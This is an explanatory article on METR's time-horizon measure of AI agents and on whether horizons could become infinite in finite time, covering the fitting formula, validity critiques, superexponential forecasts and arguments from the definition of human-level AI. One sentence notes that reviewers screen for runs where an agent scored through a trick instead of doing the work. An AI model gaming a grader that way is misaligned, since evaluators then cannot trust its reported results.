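# Whether AI agents could reach unlimited time horizons in finite time

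## What a time horizon measures

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, read the results and continue until it submits an answer. Its time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. Horizons on software tasks have doubled every few months for several years. Some forecasters argue that each doubling is easier than the last, so the horizon will pass every finite length by a particular date. Others expect it to keep doubling at a steady pace, or to slow down, because long tasks accumulate errors and bring new kinds of failure.

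Both camps are mostly extrapolating from the results of one organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

### METR's procedure

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The paper starts with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing custom graphics chip code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours. The longest task takes 30 hours. A program scores every task.

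The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than the ordinary mean is. For 21 tasks, METR had no human timings and used its researchers' estimates.

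Kwa and colleagues then ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR now uses six runs, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that it updates as it tests new models. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a range of possible scores, the researchers set the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent got its score through a trick instead of doing the work.

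The last step turns these successes and failures into one number per agent. METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes, to the agent's results against the logarithm of human time. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half for any b. The exponent b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Only the ratio t/h enters the formula, so tripling the length of a task divides the odds of success by 3^b, whether the original task takes one minute or ten hours.

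Take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of four hours:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success if b = 1 | Chance of success if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 0.4% |

This agent's 80% horizon is one hour with b = 1 and two hours with b = 2. In the second case, (2/4)² is 1/4, and 1/(1 + 1/4) is 0.8. The horizon at any success rate p is h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of roughly 0.8 to 1, so the b = 1 column is more realistic.

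The 50% and 80% horizons are calculated from the same two fitted numbers. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, pointed out in a later note for METR that an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent improves on very long tasks, the ones it completes a fifth of the time. The improvement flattens the whole fitted curve, and the formula has no third parameter to keep the upper part unchanged.

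Horizons at very high success rates are even less reliable. Under b = 1, the invented agent's 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes, but that figure comes almost entirely from the shape of the formula rather than from data. Kwa estimates that a real measurement would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% of them faulty.

### How far to trust the scale

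METR's method is related to item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. In the standard version, the analyst estimates the difficulty of each question from the answers people give. METR instead measures difficulty by the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task, so its results are in minutes and hours, which are easier to understand than abstract ability points. The results' validity therefore depends on human time being a decent proxy for how hard a task is for an AI.

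On the whole, tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data on 228 tasks, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for an AI rises with the logarithm of human time at a different rate than it does elsewhere. Successive doublings of the horizon may therefore not represent equal gains in capability, and much of the argument about whether doublings get easier is about this difference.

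In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's human timings come from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Kwa and colleagues had themselves found that the times depend heavily on who does the tasks. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers; one fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times and not the maintainers'.

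Dropping failed human attempts biases time horizons in the opposite direction, making them too short. If half of the people who try a task give up, the average time of those who finished understates how long the task takes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts and found horizons 28–47% longer. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation it tested, so these choices affected the trend less than the level. METR may also have assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, which could still distort the trend, but the public data do not allow a test of this.

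Long time horizons are hard to measure because METR needs tasks that an agent mostly fails in order to locate the point where it succeeds half the time, and METR has been running out of such tasks for the best agents. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR marks any estimate above 16 hours on this task suite as unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

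### Common misreadings

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up, so an agent with a long horizon could finish in minutes. An agent could also run all weekend and have a short horizon.

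An agent can also fail at tasks shorter than its time horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The smooth curve averages over tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. A lot of work is worth handing to an agent only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may be no use for some ten-minute jobs.

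METR's tasks are self-contained and its human testers start with little background on them, so a two-hour task is best thought of as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employee who knows the project might need far less time.

Time horizons also depend on the domain. When METR applied the same method to other domains, it found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. On present evidence, a claim that the time horizon will become unlimited is a claim about software and research tasks that a program can grade.

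A long task here means one in which later steps depend on earlier ones, like debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task on METR's definition, because a thousand people could each solve one. Without this condition, the dispute over unlimited time horizons would be trivial, since any agent that can do one short task can do a million of them.

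### Why milestones become task lengths

Most people who forecast AI want to know when it will have particular capabilities, such as writing large applications unaided or replacing a team of programmers. They can extrapolate a time-horizon chart directly only to a task length, such as 167 hours. So they decide how long a task an AI would have to manage before they would credit it with the capability, then estimate when the trend will reach that length.

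METR itself chose one month, which it counts as 167 working hours because people do not work around the clock. Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons, both of them judgements about what a month of work involves. Richard Ngo had proposed in 2023 that an AI that could outperform most knowledgeable humans who had a month for the same task would exceed human performance at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. New hires also start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge that METR's short tasks leave out. Kwa and colleagues note that their forecast concerns month-long software tasks, which is narrower than the general system Ngo had in mind.

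*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses other milestones, projecting when the trend will cross a workday (8 hours), a workweek (40), a workmonth (167) and a workyear (2,000). Some forecasts instead predict how long the horizon will be on a given date. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes an earlier median guess of 24 hours for the best software horizon at the end of 2026. Shortly after that guess, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already halfway to that figure.

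The meaning of a time horizon becomes less clear as the horizon gets longer. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the project with no feedback. He sees no right answer because METR's suite had no tasks that involve interacting with a human.

METR estimates that OpenAI's o1 model has a time horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching 167 hours from there would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, reaching 167 hours would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years longer. If each doubling took twice as long, it would take 4.8 years longer. Changes in the doubling time therefore affect the projected date much more than errors in today's estimate.

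### What "unlimited" could mean

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same, which gives a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. It is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking, which bends the line upwards, and subexponential when the doubling time gets longer. A time horizon that rose by two hours every year would be growing subexponentially.

If it continues forever, any of the three kinds of growth, even two hours a year, can take the horizon past every finite length. The strong claim in this dispute is that the horizon will pass every finite length before a fixed date. Only superexponential growth could do that, and only if the doubling times shrink fast enough.

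People on both sides also talk of horizons becoming "effectively" unbounded, but they can mean quite different things by it. Taken literally, an infinite 50% horizon means that the success rate never drops below one half, however long the task. This requires less than godlike ability, since, as Kwa and colleagues note, an AI that could do every task human experts can do, with a success rate of at least 50%, would have an infinite 50% horizon by definition. METR's formula cannot describe such an agent, because with any finite h and positive b, success approaches zero as tasks get longer. The agent's real curve would have to level off above one half, and with a finite set of tasks nobody could distinguish it from a curve that starts to drop just past the longest one.

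A weaker meaning of "unlimited" is that the horizon is longer than any project a person would take on. A 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours. An agent that starts with a one-hour horizon and doubles it every six months, with no acceleration, reaches that length in a little over eight years. Under this meaning, people who expect steady exponential growth also expect unlimited horizons, and the only disagreement is about when they will arrive.

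Or the speaker may mean that task length no longer limits the agent. An agent might complete 60% of tasks at every length, whether they take an hour, a week or a year, and fail the rest because they require a skill it lacks. Its 50% horizon would be infinite, and it would have no 80% horizon. If it completed only 40% at every length, it would have no 50% horizon either, even though length still wouldn't affect its success rate. Faulty tasks can produce the same effect in a benchmark. Kwa observes that if 2% of the tasks in a suite were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

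## How shrinking doubling times can reach infinity

A time horizon can exceed every finite length before a fixed date only if it doubles infinitely many times by then, so its doubling times must have a finite sum. Mathematicians call such growth a finite-time blow-up.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. The doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92 months, and so on. Ten of them take 26.1 months, 20 take 35.1 and 50 take 39.8. The total keeps rising but never reaches 40 months.

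In general, let the first doubling take a time T and let each later one take r times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is

t = T + Tr + Tr² + … + Tr^(n−1)

Multiplying both sides by r and subtracting the result from the original cancels everything except the first and last terms:

t = T(1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

If r is below 1, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total time approaches T* = T/(1 − r). With T = 4 months and r = 0.9, T* is 40 months. If r is exactly 1, n doublings take nT, which has no upper limit, and the growth is ordinary exponential.

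After n doublings the horizon is its starting value H0 multiplied by 2^n. Solving the equation above for n and substituting gives the horizon at any time t before T*:

H(t) = H0 (1 − t/T*)^(−c), where c = ln 2 / (−ln r)

For r = 0.9, c is about 6.58. Each time the time left until T* halves, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^c, or about 96. An agent that starts at 16 hours reaches about 1,530 hours at month 20, 146,000 at month 30 and 14 million at month 35.

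*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used this rule for the superexponential case in its forecast for AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the central estimate for the first is 4.5 months, which puts the blow-up at 45 months. The forecast gave the rule in words, and titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, worked out the formula for the curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal then used it to calculate the horizon for 2030, which is after the blow-up, and got a complex number with a negative real part.

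That alone doesn't refute the rule. A model can be useful up to some date and meaningless afterwards, and Lifland and Jurkovic needed the curve only up to their threshold for a superhuman coder. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI systems improving AI, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Proponents think such a curve might fit better than an exponential over a large range before something stops the growth.

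### Why distant thresholds bunch together

The table shows how many months an agent with a 16-hour horizon takes to reach various lengths.

| Time horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 13.5 | 12.0 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 27.9 | 20.8 |
| 200,000 hours (100 working years) | 54.4 | 30.5 |
| 20 million hours (10,000 working years) | 81.0 | 35.3 |
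| Infinite | never | 40 |

The two assumptions give dates about six weeks apart for when the agent reaches a time horizon of one working month, because it gets there in fewer than four doublings and the doubling time has shrunk little by then. The dates are seven months apart for a working year and two years apart for 100 working years.

With constant doubling times, multiplying the threshold by 100 always adds 26.6 months. With shrinking doubling times, going from 2,000 to 200,000 hours takes 9.7 months, and the next factor of 100 takes 4.8. Each further factor of 100 takes about half as long as the one before, so all thresholds beyond 20 million hours, however large, fall within the last five months before the time horizon becomes infinite.

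A forecaster who is sure of the shrinking rule can therefore be very unsure about the milestone threshold without much effect on the forecast date, as long as the threshold is distant. Raising the horizon needed for full automation of coding from 100 working years to 10,000 delays the date by less than five months, while raising it from a working month to a working year delays the date by almost nine.

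The blow-up date, T/(1 − r), doesn't depend on the starting horizon H0 either. titotal pointed out that under the same rule, an agent could start with a horizon of a nanosecond and still reach the required horizon before the blow-up date, even if the forecaster required a trillion years. In the 40-month example, that agent would reach a trillion years a little over an hour before the end of month 40.

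This is in a sense absurd, because it assumes that an agent that can barely do anything is already on the accelerating path. Lifland had partly accepted the point in a May 2025 appendix to the forecast. He wrote that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability that growth is superexponential from there, since the arguments for superexponential growth are stronger at long horizons. He replaced the fixed probability with one that rises as the horizon grows. That change is sensible, but it means that the formula's insensitivity to the starting point is not evidence that the forecast is robust. The forecast still depends on where agents are today, through the choice of r and of when doubling times start to shrink.

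The date of the blow-up is very sensitive to r. With T still at four months, it comes after 20 months if r is 0.8, 80 months if r is 0.95 and 400 months if r is 0.99. Yet the agent's time horizon reaches 167 hours after 10.6 months with r = 0.8 and after 12.7 months with r = 0.95. The first year of observations would therefore give only a weak indication of r, especially given the error bars on real measurements, and would leave the date of the blow-up uncertain by years.

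titotal ran into this problem with METR's data. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the 11 agents then available almost equally well. Both were superexponential. One followed the shrinking rule and gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

### Superexponential growth without a blow-up

titotal's second curve is possible because doubling times can shrink forever without the total staying finite. Suppose the first doubling takes T, the second T/2, the third T/3 and the nth T/n. These times also shrink towards zero. The total is

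T × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …)

The third and fourth fractions add up to more than one half, because each is at least 1/4. So do the next four, which are each at least 1/8, and the next eight, which are each at least 1/16. There is always another such group, so the total grows past any limit, and the horizon is finite on every date.

This growth is still extremely fast. With T = 4 months and a 16-hour start, the agent whose horizon never becomes infinite passes 2,000 hours in 10.4 months and 200,000 in about 13, long before the agent in the table. The table's agent overtakes it only just before month 40, when both have doubled more than 12,000 times and their horizons in hours have over 3,700 digits. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its behaviour as the number of doublings goes to infinity, so it is of very little use in predicting when an agent will manage a year-long project.

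Forethought gives the general condition for a blow-up. If a quantity A grows at a rate f(A) that depends only on its current size, the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value upwards, so a blow-up requires that integral to be finite. Economists usually let f be a power of A, and then any power above 1 produces a blow-up. The 10% rule is one such case, with a power of about 1.15. When f is a power of A, growth is superexponential exactly when it blows up in finite time, which may be why people treat the two as the same thing.

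But if f(A) is A × log(A), growth is superexponential and the integral is infinite. The T/n example is of this type, since its doubling rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far, which is the logarithm of the horizon. Forethought concedes that in equations like these, where progress feeds back continuously, only a narrow range of functions produces growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

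A floor under the doubling time also prevents the horizon from reaching infinity in finite time. If every doubling takes at least a month, n doublings take at least n months, so growth is eventually no faster than exponential. In the 10% example, a one-month floor takes effect after 14 doublings, when the horizon is already 262,144 hours, so it doesn't delay reaching any shorter horizon. By month 40, the horizon would be over 130 million hours instead of infinite.

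If doubling times can't fall below three months, they stop shrinking after the third doubling. The agent then reaches 2,000 hours at month 22.7 instead of 20.8, and 200,000 hours at month 42.7 instead of 30.5. Any such limit keeps the time horizon from reaching infinity in finite time, but its effect on a forecast depends largely on whether the shrinking stops before or after the threshold being forecast.

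### From calendar time to effective compute

Agents improve because developers train them with more computing power and find algorithms that get more out of it, not because time passes. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses ten times as much compute and its algorithms need a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises 30-fold.

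A steady trend in time horizons over several years could reflect steady growth in effective compute. In its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, therefore extrapolates horizons against effective compute instead of dates. It estimates how much effective compute went with each past horizon, extends that relationship, and uses a separate forecast of effective compute to convert the result into a calendar date.

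The shape of the restated trend depends on the doubling difficulty factor, d. If one doubling of the horizon takes k doublings of effective compute, the next takes d × k, the one after that d² × k, and so on. If d is 1, every horizon doubling requires the same proportional increase in effective compute, and if d is above 1, the required increases grow. If d is below 1, they shrink and the series has a finite sum, as before, so infinitely many horizon doublings take k/(1 − d) doublings of effective compute.

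A hypothetical agent with a 16-hour horizon, k = 2 and d = 0.9 would reach an infinite horizon after 20 doublings of effective compute, an increase of about a million times. If effective compute doubles every two months, the first horizon doubling takes four months and the horizon becomes infinite at month 40, as in the earlier example. As long as effective compute grows at a constant exponential rate, r equals d.

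They differ when that rate changes. The next table keeps d at 0.9 and compares three paths for effective compute: it doubles every two months throughout, it slows at month 20 to doubling every four months, or it stops growing after 15 doublings. The last three columns give months from the start.

| Time horizon | Effective compute needed, relative to the start | Steady growth | Slower growth from month 20 | No growth after 15 doublings |
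|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 64 times | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2,000 hours | 1,350 times | 20.8 | 21.6 | 20.8 |
| 200,000 hours | 38,500 times | 30.5 | 40.9 | never |
| Infinite | 1.05 million times | 40 | 60 | never |

If effective compute stops growing after 15 doublings, the horizon stops at about 146,000 hours. If it stops after ten, a thousandfold increase, the horizon stops at about 1,530 hours, or roughly nine working months. A value of d below 1 thus implies that the horizon becomes infinite only if effective compute reaches a particular amount. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists several things that could slow progress toward that amount, including limits on chip production, investment, energy and the recruitment of researchers.

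Time horizons would still become infinite eventually if growth in effective compute slowed but never stopped, though this could take a long time. If effective compute rose by its starting amount every two months, instead of doubling, time horizons would take about 175,000 years to become infinite.

A chart of horizons against dates is not enough to tell whether horizon doublings are getting easier, because the doubling time also depends on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose d is 0.9 but effective compute grows 10% more slowly during each successive horizon doubling. The two effects cancel, so the chart shows a straight line even though each doubling is easier than the last. Doubling times can also shrink without doublings getting easier, if effective compute is growing faster than it used to.

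### Easier doublings and faster research

AI itself could make effective compute grow faster. If agents do part of AI research, better agents may find improvements sooner, which leads to still better agents. This feedback can shorten doubling times when d is exactly 1, or even when d is above 1 if the feedback is strong enough.

Forecasters sometimes call both routes superexponential growth, which makes them easy to confuse. In the same appendix, Lifland distinguished "inherent" superexponentiality, which comes from longer tasks needing less and less additional progress, from the speed-up due to automated AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic had applied the research speed-up to all their scenarios, including the one they labelled exponential, so that scenario was also superexponential in calendar time, as titotal noted.

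A single expression shows where each route enters. The calendar time for a horizon doubling is

(doublings of effective compute needed) / (doublings of effective compute per month)

Easier tasks multiply the numerator of this fraction by d at each doubling, and faster research raises the denominator. If d is 1 and each horizon doubling makes effective compute grow 11% faster, doubling times shrink by 10%, and the horizon follows the same 40-month curve as before. If both effects operate at that strength, r is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the horizon reaches infinity at month 21. A forecaster who credits each cause with all of an observed speed-up counts the same evidence twice and gets a date that is much too early.

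The two routes to the 40-month curve differ in how much effective compute an infinite horizon requires. With d = 0.9 it takes a million times the effective compute, while with d = 1 it takes an infinite amount, so hardware and algorithms would have to keep improving without end. That is impossible if there are limits on both the number of chips and what algorithms can get out of a fixed number of them.

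Forethought describes a simple version of the research route, which the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over the work that keeps it doubling. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. That total is T/(1 − r) with T = 2 years and r = 0.5. In practice, new ideas get harder to find, and chip factories take time to build however fast the researchers think.

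Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates a chance of about 60% that the feedback would overcome such obstacles, at least initially, and software progress would keep accelerating after AI has automated AI research. The estimate rests on a measure of the returns to software research, which has a median of 1.2. Values above 1 favour acceleration. The paper also calls this measure r, but it is not a ratio of doubling times.

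Another obstacle for the research route is the time each loop takes to design a system, train it and put it to work on its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time. Suppose each loop takes six months, and successive loops bring one, two, four and eight doublings of the horizon. The average doubling time within each loop falls from six months to about three weeks within two years. But only a finite number of loops fit before any date, and each adds a finite number of doublings, so the horizon never becomes infinite on this path.

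Feedback can cause a blow-up only if the time each loop takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Loops that take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough because their total time grows without limit, as it does for doublings that take T/n. Since training a system and running experiments take time, Forethought considers it highly unlikely that loops can become arbitrarily short, and regards superexponential growth without a blow-up as the default for this kind of feedback.

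The argument has a gap when A is a time horizon, because it assumes that no single loop can take the horizon from finite to infinite. A single release could in principle do this, without an infinite series of doublings first, if the new system's success rate levelled off above one half as tasks got longer.

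## Whether human-level AI must have an infinite time horizon

The formulas for shrinking doubling times show how a time horizon could become infinite, but they give no reason to expect doubling times to shrink. One reason forecasters offer requires no data and is based on what it would mean for an AI to be as good as a human.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made this argument in March 2025 in a comment on METR's first time-horizon chart. Suppose an AI completes tasks that take professionals 10 years, with close to 100% reliability. If horizons grow exponentially, 160-year tasks are four doublings away, which might take two more years. Kokotajlo found it hard to believe that such an AI would be stuck on the longer tasks. He argued that at some point it must jump to doing tasks of any length as well as professionals do.

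An earlier version of the METR paper by Kwa and colleagues contained the same argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do whatever human experts can. If anyone ever builds AGI, they wrote, the long-run trend in horizons will be faster than exponential, and the curve will go vertical on the date of deployment. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that does at least as well as skilled humans on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon.
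2. A time horizon that grows exponentially is finite on every date.
3. Somebody will build such an AI.
4. Therefore, time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

Kwa, writing for METR (2026), still calls this a good argument, although the paper's later version claims only that AGI "could technically have" an infinite horizon. Nobody disputes that exponential growth stays finite, but people disagree about what kind of horizon becomes infinite, whether human-level AI will arrive, and whether the conclusion should change forecasts.

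### Absolute and human-relative horizons

METR borrowed its one-month milestone from Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Ngo called a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts, but not the system, are limited to time t. A one-second AGI would answer trivia questions and recognise objects in pictures. A one-hour AGI would sit exams and do most of the tasks in white-collar jobs.

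On this definition, an AI that beats experts however long they have is a t-AGI for every t, so it has an infinite time horizon. Ngo thought that extending the horizon beyond one year makes little difference, because people can almost always split longer projects into parts that don't require the full context. If he is right, a one-year AGI would already have an unlimited horizon in practice. But at least in mathematics, finding the right way to split up a problem is often the hard part. An AI that reasoned like an average undergraduate at enormous speed might match a year of a mathematician's work but not 50 years of it.

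METR measures an absolute horizon, which is the task length at which an AI reaches a fixed success rate, such as 50%, regardless of how often people succeed. Task length is based on how long people take. A human-relative horizon is instead the task length up to which the AI does at least as well as skilled humans given the same tasks.

In a hypothetical chart of success rate against task length, with length on a logarithmic scale, the curve for skilled humans slopes down because people also fail more often on longer tasks. The AI's curve starts higher, falls more steeply and crosses the human curve at five hours. The AI is more reliable than people only on tasks shorter than five hours, so its human-relative horizon is five hours. Its absolute horizon is the task length at which its own success rate is 50%, which doesn't depend on the human curve.

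If later AIs' success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer, the AI and human curves cross at a longer task length. Once the AI's success rate falls no faster than the human one, the curves no longer cross at long lengths. The AI is then ahead at every length, so its human-relative horizon is infinite. But its success rate may still drop below 50% at a few hours and approach zero on longer tasks, in which case its absolute horizon is finite.

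An AI could also have an infinite time horizon and still be worse than people at every task length. If people complete 90% of tasks at every length and the AI completes 60%, its 50% time horizon is infinite.

A human-level AI has an infinite human-relative horizon by definition. It has an infinite 50% horizon, as METR defines it, only if people themselves succeed at least half the time on tasks of every length. When another commenter pressed Kokotajlo on this, he conceded that horizons on METR's definition logically could grow smoothly for the next billion years without ever reaching infinity. Even a superintelligence might fail at half of the tasks that would take a person a million years.

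This is a serious problem for the argument, because the trend that forecasters extrapolate is in absolute horizons. One participant in the discussion concluded that we have to define the horizon either so that it must eventually grow faster than exponentially, or so that some unknown finite length already matches the best humans. The participant became less convinced by the argument from definition and more interested in Kokotajlo's separate argument that longer tasks need fewer and fewer new skills.

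### How long is a task that most people never finish?

Whether people succeed at least half the time on very long tasks depends on how the length of those tasks is measured. METR times only the people who succeed, which might be acceptable for a two-hour task but doesn't work for the longest ones.

Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after many highly skilled mathematicians had failed. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who succeed, so this would count as a seven-year task, even though hardly any mathematician could have done it in a lifetime. An AI with a ten-year horizon would complete half of the tasks that took successful people ten years. If most people who attempt such tasks never succeed, the AI would have overtaken humans while its time horizon was still finite.

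METR could instead count the failures, which would make the measured lengths longer. It could even define a task's length as the time by which half of the skilled people who try it have finished. People given that much time would, by definition, succeed half the time at every length, and an AI that matched them would have an infinite 50% horizon. The premise would then hold, but only on a scale that METR hasn't used. Tasks that most people never finish, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, would have no length on that scale.

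A further difficulty with Kokotajlo's 160-year task is that nobody lives long enough to do it. A forecaster could treat it as a year's work for 160 people. But people in large teams spend much of their time briefing each other and waiting for each other's work, so 20 people might achieve far more in eight years than 160 people in one.

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* adds a second variable, n, for the number of people in a team. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together for time t. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as an AI that beats all eight billion people working together for a year. An AI could therefore have an infinite horizon relative to one person and still lose to a large company.

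### Assuming that human-level AI arrives

The argument also assumes that somebody will build an AI that matches people on tasks of every length. If exponential growth can't produce one, a sceptic can conclude that the current path doesn't lead to human-level AI.

A forecaster could predict superexponential growth because they expect a known cause, such as automated research, to speed up progress. That is a reason to expect human-level AI sooner. But they could also predict it only because they believe human-level AI is coming and that exponential growth would never reach the infinite horizon they think it requires. This second reason doesn't justify an earlier date. If anything, someone who had thought a one-month horizon would be enough, and then learns that it has to be infinite, should move their date back because there is further to go.

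Kokotajlo's side can reply that there are independent reasons to think such an AI is possible. One worry about long tasks is that language models need much more computing power as the record of their earlier work gets longer. With the standard design, ten times as much text can require about 100 times as much computation. But people don't need ten times as much memory at every step for a ten-year project as for a one-year one, so there must be some way to avoid this growth, even if it requires a new design.

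This is decent evidence that human-level AI is possible, but it doesn't show when to expect it. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that an AI will match people on tasks of every length by 2035 must give at least a 30% chance that human-relative horizons will grow faster than exponentially by then. The forecaster can't use the argument from definition to check whether 30% is right.

It is also compatible with almost any growth path before horizons become infinite. Horizons could double every seven months until they reach 20 years, then become infinite with the next release. They could also grow subexponentially for a decade before becoming infinite.

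Kokotajlo's comment paired the argument with a specific rule, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which he and Eli Lifland had calculated would lead to AGI in 2028. METR left superexponential forecasts out of its paper because it could not choose between a 10% and a 20% speed-up without relying heavily on prior beliefs. Using 20% instead of 10% halves the time until the horizon becomes infinite.

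Ngo and Kokotajlo had disagreed about the path two years earlier, in the comments on Ngo's post. Ngo guessed, in what he called a very haphazard answer, that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, or double about every five and a half months. Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate, because AIs would generalise from shorter tasks to longer ones and would also speed up AI research. Evidence could support or refute these causal claims, but neither depends on how human-level AI is defined.

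### When the measure accelerates and the AI doesn't

Suppose someone had measured chess programs by how many seconds per move a grandmaster would need to beat the best one. The number would have risen steadily for years, then shot up to infinity soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because no amount of time would have been enough. A direct measure of playing strength would show the programs continuing to improve, with no such spike. The time-based measure would have stopped working because it depended on grandmasters being able to win.

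Human-relative horizons would behave the same way. They can become infinite while AIs improve no faster than before, so an infinite horizon is not evidence of explosive growth in ability.

The 40-month example from earlier shows how this can distort a forecast. An agent starts with a 16-hour horizon, which takes four months to double the first time. Suppose that its ability improves at a steady rate and that it will be good enough to automate coding at month 30. That same level of ability corresponds to a horizon of about 2,900 hours if the horizon doubles every four months throughout, but about 146,000 hours if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

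Suppose a forecaster chose 2,900 hours as the milestone threshold while assuming steady doubling. The forecaster then accepts that horizons must become infinite and switches to shrinking doubling times, but keeps the same threshold. The new curve passes 2,900 hours at month 22, which moves the forecast eight months earlier even though nothing about the agent has changed.

A critic raised a similar concern about the AI Futures Project's timelines model, arguing that the definition of human-level AI affects how horizons relate to ability but gives no information about how fast ability grows. The project replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace a coding staff, so it makes sense to define the requirement by horizon. That is a fair defence of using horizons, but the forecaster still has to choose the threshold and the growth curve together.

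Some forecasts have a threshold that doesn't depend on the curve. For example, if a forecast predicts when an AI will complete a particular 2,000-hour project, an earlier bend in the curve means an earlier date. But the argument from definition can't show that the bend comes before 2,000 hours.

### METR's horizons, recomputed against people

METR's data include the failures of its human testers, so it is possible to calculate human-relative horizons for real AIs. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post from 2026, does this by finding where METR's fitted curve for each AI crosses the one for its human testers. With METR's formula from earlier, the two success rates are equal when

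(t/h_A)^(b_A) = (t/h_H)^(b_H)

Here A stands for the AI and H for humans. Taking logarithms gives the length at which the curves cross:

ln t = (b_A ln h_A − b_H ln h_H) / (b_A − b_H)

If the AI's curve is only slightly steeper than the human one, the denominator is close to zero and t is very large. If the two are equally steep and the AI starts out ahead, the curves never cross.

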